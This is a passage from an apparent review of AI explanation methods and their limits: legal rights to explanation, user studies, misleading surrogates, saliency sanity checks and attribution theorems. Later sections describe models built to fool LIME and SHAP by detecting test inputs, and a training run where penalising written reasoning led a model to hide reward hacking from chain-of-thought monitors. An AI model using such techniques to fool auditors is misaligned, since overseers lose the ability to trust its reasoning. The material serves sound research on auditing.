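Checking whether an explanation is faithful can require other people's data. An expert in the Vienna case recommended giving CK the formula, the value the company had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the company used the same rule for everyone, but it would also have exposed information about other customers.

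The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court must decide case by case, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

This is much like the different levels of access that Tomsett and colleagues proposed, because the applicant gets a short account and an examiner gets the evidence behind it. However, the applicant may have to trust the examiner's check, and the process can be very slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's ruling, and the court in Vienna then still had to apply it.

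The EU is revising the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus package. An early compromise text among member states seemed to drop a proposed change to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The final text depends on negotiations with the European Parliament, so the existing Articles 15 and 22 remain in force for now.

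### The AI Act and American credit law

The GDPR right mainly helps people when a machine makes the decision alone. If a loan officer looks at the score but really makes the decision themselves, the applicant may not be able to use that right.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the organisation must explain what part the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring.

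Applicants will probably get little use out of the right to explanation in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before then, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The right to explanation seems to have applied since August anyway, because the European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in a different chapter, among the Act's remedies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the official text of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, delays the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

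Some people may have to wait longer, because under the Omnibus the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps its old model could remain outside Article 86 for years. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, the Article 86 right is also likely to have a limited effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the older right in the GDPR.

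American law is simpler on credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to refusals whether or not a lender uses a machine. A lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, or tell them they have a right to ask for them, according to the official interpretation of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" isn't enough. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, as the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains.

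In 2023 the CFPB warned lenders that use AI that ticking a reason on its sample forms often wouldn't be enough to explain a credit denial. It has since archived that guidance, so lenders can't rely on it as the regulator's current view, but Regulation B itself requires them to give specific reasons.

For the refused applicant, the reasons would be a missed payment and insufficient income. The applicant couldn't work out from these how much more they need to earn, which a counterfactual would show. The lender also has a technical choice to make, because the principal reason depends on the baseline the applicant is compared with. Income counted against this applicant when the baseline was the average applicant, but in their favour when it was someone with no income.

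### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A right to an explanation is useful only if people can use the explanation they receive. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that predicted the prices of flats from two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. For each model, half the participants saw its formula and half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose flats for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so any differences between the groups came from how the model was presented. For each flat, participants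 first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict, so they had learned something about how it worked. But they didn't use the model any better. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. Yet those who saw the two-feature formula followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its formula.

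The researchers also included an invented flat that the model was bound to price far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both formulas added $350,000 for each bathroom without taking account of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Anyone who could read the formula could have noticed the problem, but the participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's bad prediction than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

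Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much information that they missed the strange layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw a model. Those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than the equivalent groups had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and for them the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared.

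This is strong evidence against assuming that more information about a model always helps, because the experiments were large, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the main results held up when they repeated the experiments. It also shows that someone can predict what a model will do and still fail to notice when it is wrong, though people often treat these as one ability. Even prediction can be hard to improve, as it was for the AI agents in Karvonen and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

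However, the flat-price experiments tested people who were using a model, as the loan officer does, rather than people who wanted to contest a decision about themselves. A refused applicant has only one case to think about, knows its facts well, and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. The participants also saw a general formula, whereas an applicant would see a notice about one decision. The results are therefore a poor guide to whether counterfactuals help applicants.

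### Designing for a particular question and audience

Defenders of explanation reply that a formula is a poor way to tell whether the model is wrong about a particular flat. It shows how the model combines the features, but the user needs to know whether this flat is unlike the ones the model handles well. People coped much better when the researchers told them that a flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator asking why a lender refused a particular person may need a different approach from a data scientist debugging the model or a manager using it to make a business decision.

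The reply is partly convincing, but the note that helped was a warning about the flat, not an explanation of the model. A lender could similarly warn its officers about unusual applications without explaining the score. For spotting mistakes, a simple warning may be more useful than an explanation. But a warning that their case is unusual would not tell applicants which fact to correct.

People could also use this reply to excuse any failure. If an explanation doesn't help, its defenders can always say that the designers chose the wrong format for that audience. Designers can avoid this by choosing the audience and the use beforehand, as Bhatt and colleagues advise, and then measuring whether the explanation works.

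The test for the lender could be fairly simple. Researchers could give volunteers a set of financial records, some containing an error such as a payment wrongly marked as missed, and have the model refuse every volunteer a loan. One group would get a short list of reasons, as in American law, a second would get the notice with counterfactuals, and a third would get the formula. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the error, and how many of those with correct records could work out what would get them the loan. Loan officers would need a separate test of how often they overruled the model when it was wrong and accepted its decision when it was right.

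## Can a convincing explanation hide unacceptable behaviour?

The lender in these examples describes its model honestly, but a lender with a discriminatory model could look for a description that makes the model seem fair. Honest developers could also produce such a description by accident if they choose explanations that look right to them. The dispute is over how much an auditor learns about a model from a satisfactory explanation, which depends on how often unacceptable models also have satisfactory explanations.

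### The bail experiment

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with a model for bail decisions. American judges have to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released before trial. The researchers had records of about 32,000 defendants released between 1990 and 2009, with 37 facts about each.

They first asked 47 law students which of these facts a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were clearly the top choices to leave out, and the top choices to use were previous jail time and any past failure to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that went against these preferences by using race and gender and ignoring the other two facts. The model consisted of if-then rules, one of which classed African American men who paid no rent as risky. It classified 83% of held-out defendants correctly.

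Next they made three surrogates of this model. Their software searched for a short set of readable rules that agreed with the model as often as possible. To make a misleading surrogate, they removed every candidate rule that used race or gender. For one version they also made the software favour rules that used the two facts the students wanted.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, chosen at random. They then answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

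| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate A | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate B | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate C | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

In their written reasons, the students mostly discussed whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They approved the model despite a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had only around ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a gap as large as 9.1% versus 88% would rarely arise by chance.

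Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and explanations of acceptable models always satisfy readers. If explanations of unacceptable models satisfy readers 88% of the time, a satisfactory explanation should raise the auditor's estimate to only 53%. If they satisfy readers 9.1% of the time, as the model's own rules did, it should raise the estimate to 92%.

The 88% comes from a surrogate that researchers designed to mislead. But a well-meaning company could produce a similar one, for example by removing race from the surrogate's inputs. All three surrogates agreed with the model almost equally often, so the usual test of a surrogate would hardly distinguish them.

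Race and gender may still matter in the model the students approved, even though rules that use neither can reproduce 98.2% of its outputs. The other 1.8% of 32,000 defendants is about 580 people, and they may be the ones the model treats differently because of their race.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A surrogate can agree with a model and still give the wrong reasons because features often go together. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone born abroad and approves everyone else. A surrogate refuses everyone whose credit history is shorter than three years. They agree on 980 of 1,000 applicants:

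| | Short credit history | Longer credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 190 people: both refuse | 10 people: only the model refuses |
| Born in the country | 10 people: only the surrogate refuses | 790 people: both approve |

The model never uses credit history, so an immigrant who spends ten years building one will still be refused. Yet a rule about credit history looks like ordinary caution, and 98% agreement makes it look accurate.

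Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation's agreement with the model can even reach 100%. In their proof, two features are always equal for real people, and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. More generally, a misleading surrogate is possible when simple rules can predict the forbidden features closely enough from the permitted ones. Counting agreements on real cases can't expose a perfect imitation. An auditor has to create a case in which the features no longer match, for instance by changing only a refused applicant's country of birth.

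### Models built to fool an explanation method

A developer can also mislead people by changing the model instead of the explanation. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can alter a biased model so that it looks unbiased when explained with LIME or with SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values.

Both methods change some of an applicant's features and run the model on the results. Many of these artificial applicants are unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The developer therefore trains a program to recognise artificial applicants and applies a harmless rule to them, while using the discriminatory rule for real applicants. The explanation method collects most of its decisions from the harmless rule, so it reports harmless reasons. Some Volkswagen diesel cars similarly used software that reduced emissions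 when it detected a test.

*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) warns that LIME can be manipulated and that companies can use explanations to make harmful models look acceptable. This attack takes deliberate effort, and the model still discriminates against real applicants. An auditor could find that discrimination by comparing real applicants who are alike in most respects but were born in different countries. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a capable model may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed it to.

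### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Saliency maps can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues wrote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that researchers had often let visual appeal guide the design of these methods. Adebayo's team tested whether the maps depended on the model at all by replacing the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change.

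Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same after the researchers scrambled every layer. Guided Backprop traces the output back towards the pixels and discards negative values along the way. Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM, which finds the regions that matter in one of the network's last layers. GradCAM by itself passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

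Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. After several layers of the network were scrambled, people could still make out a bird in its map, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. This happens partly because the scores depend on the picture as well as the network. If a white digit stands on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the network has learned, and the shape of the digit appears in any network's map.

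Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, which might convince someone that the network had learned to recognise zeros. An edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a network or training data, also produced pictures very similar to some saliency maps.

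*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed the original test, arguing that the results depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to identify the digit and another the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked different for a random network. A method that fails the original test may therefore still provide information about the model in other settings. But judging a map by its looks is still unreliable, because in an ordinary photograph of one bird, a faithful map and a mere outline can look the same.

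*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image model designed to be interpretable, and reports that scrambling the weights changed the maps considerably. Passing the test rules out one serious failure, but a map can depend on the weights and still misdescribe what the network does with the image.

Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by editing the horse photographs to confirm what the saliency map suggested about the tag.

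### The impossibility result for feature attribution

Attribution scores can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods with two properties that researchers usually consider strengths.

The first property is completeness, which means that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

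$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $\phi_j$ is the share of feature $j$, $f(x)$ is the output for this applicant, and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. The other property is linearity. If a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's share must depend on that feature's effect alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

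Suppose a lender is considering two new models that treat income differently and everything else the same. The table shows how much each adds to an applicant's score:

| Income | 0 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An applicant earns 40,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Because the method satisfies completeness and linearity, it must give income a share of +2.0 under both models. But a rise to 50,000 would help the applicant under Model A and hurt them under Model B.

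The applicant can't tell from the share which model they face. Let $q$ be the probability that someone who sees +2.0 concludes that a higher income would lower the score. That person will be right about Model B with probability $q$ and about Model A with probability $1-q$. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the explanation and tossed a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant that someone might want to tell apart, there are two models that differ in this way but have the same attributions. Two models can also behave identically near the applicant and have different attributions. A positive share therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature will raise the output, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. For example, a regulator who sees a share of zero for age can't conclude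 that another year would leave the score unchanged.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes something outside the range in question. A single training example outside that range is enough. The type of model must also be flexible enough to bend as Model B does. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but the lender's original formula is not, so attribution still gives correct information about that formula.

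One objection is that this worst-case result shows that a misleading model exists, not that training is likely to produce one. A lender could also rule out Model B by requiring that the score never fall as income rises, although applicants would then know the direction of income's effect without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues answer the objection partly with experiments on eight standard datasets, in which these methods also failed to predict the models' behaviour reliably. People do make the mistaken inference in practice. In one study of clinical trials, researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

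The theorem rules out inferring the answer from the shares alone, but simpler methods still work. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger ones, an auditor who can query the model can run it again with the new value, as the lender did to find the income that would get the loan.

### Written reasoning under pressure

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. A chain of thought does not always faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates.

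An accident at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning reveal less of its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

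Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and this number rose by the same 26%. Its silent shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

This is only one small run, but Google also did a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. There, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely reason it stopped in the first run.

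Rewarding an explanation for how it reads can therefore make it more convincing without improving the behaviour. Researchers do the same by hand when they adjust a saliency method until its maps look sensible, as does a company that treats persuasion as the goal. It is safer to reward accuracy that someone can check independently, as Bazzani and Mossing did when they penalised claims that contradicted the text a model had read.

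Researchers disagree about how soon written reasoning will stop being useful. OpenAI tested whether models could control how they wrote their reasoning when instructed to, and most did badly. They often kept breaking the instruction after detecting that they were doing so. The poor results are encouraging because a model that can't control its reasoning may also be unable to disguise it. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

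The evidence on training is also mixed. In OpenAI's tests, control improved somewhat with model size but fell with further training and longer thinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that control can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that models wrote. It also finds that better base models can solve more problems without writing anything down, and predicts that monitoring will become harder as models grow. The Google accident raises a separate worry because training changed what the model disclosed without anyone telling it to hide anything.

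### Checking an explanation against the model

Defenders of explanation methods reply that people should treat an explanation as a claim and test it. If a surrogate attributes refusals to a short credit history, an auditor can lengthen the history on a refused application and resubmit it. In the earlier example, the model would refuse again, and the surrogate would fail the test despite its 98% agreement.

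Lakkaraju and Bastani have some evidence that asking questions helps. They let the six remaining students explore the bail model through software that could show, for example, separate rules for defendants of different races. Only one was willing to deploy the model. Six people are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result was much closer to the 9.1% for the model's own rules than to the 88% for the worst surrogate.

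Testing requires access to the model and computing time. Trying ten values for each of the 37 facts about a defendant takes 370 runs, and doing the same for both members of every pair of facts takes 66,600. Some faults may depend on three or more facts. These runs take little computing time on a simple model, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the auditor has to choose which changes to try. Some changes also produce descriptions of unrealistic people, which a dishonest developer's model could detect.

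Changing one feature also can't reveal every kind of unfairness. Suppose the lender replaced its discriminatory model with the surrogate, so that credit history decided every case. Changing an applicant's country of birth would now have no effect, but the lender would still refuse 190 of the 200 people born abroad and only 10 of the other 800. The auditor has to compare refusal rates between groups to find this. Hall and colleagues recommend testing for such differences directly, and say explanations are better for understanding a model than for deciding whether to trust it.

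One example is a model that predicted which credit card customers would default. Shapley values showed that it relied heavily on whether customers had made their latest payment on time, which would probably reassure most bankers. But a plot of the model's errors showed that it relied on this too much. It often failed to predict default by customers who had just paid on time, and repayment by those who had just paid late. The model was probably not trustworthy, even though the explanation was accurate and sounded sensible.

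Hall and colleagues also advise developers to combine surrogates with methods that work on the model directly. In one demonstration, they trained a model on data from a formula they had written, so they knew which features interacted. A surrogate tree and graphs drawn from the model's own outputs both pointed to the same interactions.

Using several methods takes more work, and their agreement is useful only if they can fail independently. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs, so the same trick can fool both. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, so both would give income a share of +2.0 in both Model A and Model B. Combining an attribution with a test on matched pairs of real applicants would be better.

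### Models interpretable by design

In 2019, Rudin proposed avoiding the problem by using readable models for high-stakes decisions. The bail experiment supports her proposal better than it supports any explanation method. Nearly all the students who saw the model's own rules rejected it, without needing special software. Hall and colleagues also recommend readable models for decisions that could change someone's life, partly because people need to know how a model reached a wrong decision to appeal it.

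A readable model with a modest number of meaningful features may be as accurate as an unreadable one, or nearly so, as the pneumonia model showed. Building such a model takes work, though, and a lender may have to disclose more of its method than it would like. People can also miss a fault in a readable model, as they did when they failed to correct the price of the three-bathroom flat even though they could see the formula.

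Language models are harder because words and pixels don't have fixed meanings that a short formula could combine. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs tried to build the explanation into the model. They argue that most explanation methods fail because nobody trained the model to make the explanation valid. For example, a method may show that a model's activations contain some information without showing that the model uses it.

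Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before the output. In outline, the score of each possible next word is a sum:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_c a_c\, w_{c,y} + r_y$$

where $a_c$ is how strongly concept $c$ is present, $w_{c,y}$ is how much that concept favours the word $y$, and $r_y$ is everything that the named concepts don't cover. If "refused" scores 6, the model might get 3 from a concept of debt, 2 from a concept of banking and 1 from the remainder. These contributions are exact, because the model really does add them up to choose the word. A developer can also weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

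The team named the concepts with a system that sorted descriptions of millions of documents into more than 33,000 concepts, then used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and the team expects that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow with scale.

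This is good evidence against the idea that interpretability must become harder as models improve. But the sum explains only the last step. The earlier layers still determine how strongly each concept is present, and they could derive "unreliable borrower" from an applicant's name. The remainder could also carry information that no concept describes. A design like this makes testing easier, but an auditor would still have to check both possibilities. It also has to be built in before training, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to judge an existing model.

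### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The bail experiment included one unacceptable model and no acceptable one, so a student who distrusted every model would have looked like an excellent judge. The experiment therefore can't show how much more often people approve acceptable models than unacceptable ones, which an auditor needs to know.

A better experiment would use many models, half of them with unacceptable behaviour that the organisers had confirmed by direct tests. Separate teams would choose the explanations and win a prize if their models were approved. One group of auditors would see only the explanations, another could also query the models, a third would get readable models trained for the same task, and a fourth would see only accuracy figures. The organisers would count how often each group approved the acceptable models and the unacceptable ones.

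If auditors who saw only the explanations approved far more of the acceptable models than the unacceptable ones, despite the teams' strong incentive to mislead them, a convincing explanation would be evidence of acceptable behaviour. If they approved both kinds about equally often, an explanation would be close to worthless on its own. Results from the group that could query the models would show how much of the problem testing solves and how long it takes. The organisers should repeat the experiment with teams that have no prize to win, because most developers are not trying to deceive anyone and the results may be quite different for them.

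## Do explanations find faults that nobody suspected?

Explanations can confirm a fault that somebody already suspects. They can also reveal one that nobody has thought of, but this is much harder. A lender that suspects its model of penalising people born abroad knows which feature to check. Without that suspicion, it has to notice something odd among thousands of explanations that mostly look normal.

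Explanations have sometimes helped people find faults that nobody suspected. For example, a saliency map highlighted a tag on horse photographs that nobody had been looking for. But such successes don't show how often people study explanations and miss a fault, because missed faults rarely come to light. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant faults and check whether explanations reveal them.

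### Faults in the data, the model and the test inputs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four faults in image classifiers:

| Where the fault was | What the researchers did | Whether saliency maps revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Yes, with most methods |
| Training labels | Swapped "bird" and "dog" on 10% of the pictures | No |
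| The model | Replaced learned weights with random numbers | Not with methods such as Guided Backprop |
| Test inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | Often not to the naked eye |

They made the maps with about 15 attribution methods, including plain gradients and several variants, LIME, SHAP, and methods that trace the output backwards under modified rules. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

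The model with the planted backgrounds could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The explanation maps for whole photographs closely resembled those for the background alone, with a similarity of 0.78 to 0.98. A stricter test compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the background. The similarity was then 0.44 to 0.70 for 13 of the methods, but less than 0.1 for the other two.

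For the wrong labels, the researchers compared each picture's map with the map from a model trained on the right label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer could not have told from the map that the label was wrong. TracIn's results suggest that training-data attribution is better suited to finding wrong labels. In an early test with influence functions, a developer would have had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a mislabelled picture.

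The random weights gave the same result as the earlier randomisation tests. With the clothing pictures, maps from the wrong model looked right but contained very different numbers. For plain gradients, the maps from a clothing model and a digit model had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. A program comparing the numbers could have detected the difference, but a person looking at the maps probably wouldn't have.

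Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the model was ready to sell. The maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of a photograph.

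The model without faults got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the method. A model trained on random labels got 1 or 2, but participants rejected it mostly because it named the wrong breeds, rarely because of the maps. They gave the same reason for rejecting a model with a scrambled layer and one tested on unfamiliar breeds.

A model that had learned to recognise breeds by the backgrounds of the photographs got medians of 2 or 3. Most participants said its maps had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended it. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones, so the predictions probably looked right and participants could notice the fault only from the maps.

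The participants could also see for themselves when a chihuahua was wrongly labelled. An engineer who can't read X-rays can't check X-ray labels this way, and might rely on the maps more. The study had no group that saw the predictions without maps, so it can't show whether the maps helped.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Every test photograph contained one of the planted backgrounds, which made them easier to find. A developer who doesn't know about a fault may be looking at images without the feature that triggers it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models that estimated bone age from children's hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds.

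They added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, all the hand X-rays from children just before puberty might carry the tag. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they calculated

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

where $x$ is an image without the signal, $s$ is the signal, $f$ gives the model's answer and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. The score is the chance that adding the signal changes the answer to $j$. Models above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as sound.

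The researchers tested saliency maps, influence functions and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images. When they knew about the tag and chose X-rays that contained it, the saliency maps worked fairly well. On hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But maps of a sound model, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could easily have concluded that it relied on the tag. The maps and TCAV both struggled with the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

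When the images contained no signal, none of the methods gave a clear warning. This result was worse because each method needs the user to supply the very thing they don't know:

- A saliency map can highlight a tag only on an image that has one, and the user must also ask about the class that goes with the tag.
- TCAV tests only the concepts a user thinks of. The faulty and sound models had similar scores for ordinary medical concepts such as the wrist and finger joints.
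- Influence functions rank tagged training images highly if the user starts from a tagged image. The user then has to notice what those images have in common.

Software that proposes concepts automatically could help, but when the researchers tried a version that cuts images into segments, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some participants learned in advance about possible spurious signals and others did not. All of them rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, and the medians were:

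| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told about the signals, since a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only people who knew about the signals and saw TCAV rejected the faulty model. But people who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a 4, so the explanations made people warier. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people were warier only of the faulty model, while with influence functions they were just as wary of the sound one. A vague doubt might persuade a developer to look longer, but it doesn't tell them what to repair.

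### Claims about game-playing agents

People also see patterns in explanations that turn out to be wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents, here meaning programs that learn to play video games. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in total. Only 3 of the claims (7%) came with additional or more direct experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

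Atrey's team then tested three ideas of this kind in versions of two games that they could alter. One idea was a popular claim, and the team formed the other two by watching saliency maps.

Tests on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, cast doubt on the popular claim that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel. If the tunnel was the reason, the highlighting should have followed it when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together also changed the pattern of highlighting.

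The other two ideas came from Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it to find its way. When the researchers replaced the score with random numbers, the agent played worse, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The agent depended on the score in some way that the maps couldn't show. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies as they approached the player, but measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent pattern, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

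These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't show how many of the 46 published claims are false. The agent may also aim at tunnels in some positions and not others. But the tests show that a simple experiment can contradict a convincing interpretation of a saliency map. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore, which means treating what they suggest as ideas to test.

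### Attribution on language-model failures

More recent work has applied attribution to language models' mistakes on standard benchmarks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small models in the Qwen3 family on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and long tasks with tools. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and for an alternative that would have put the answer back on track. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' scores:

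$$\Delta = \text{score}(\text{wrong token}) - \text{score}(\text{right token})$$

A version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that revealed the horse tag, divided this difference among the words of the prompt. In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The heat map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against writing the comma, whereas in a larger model it clearly did.

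In an analysis of 57 failures in instruction following, coding and mathematics, the heat map was informative in 34, or about 60%. It was enough to show what had gone wrong in most failures on every benchmark except mathematics. A more detailed graph of how influence passed between layers explained some of the rest, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained.

Those figures cover only failures that suited the method. The researchers kept 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, and excluded the rest mainly because they couldn't find a single token that would correct the answer. If 20% of failures qualify and the heat map explains 60% of those, it explains about 12% of all failures. The real share could be higher, because the method might also work on some of the excluded failures.

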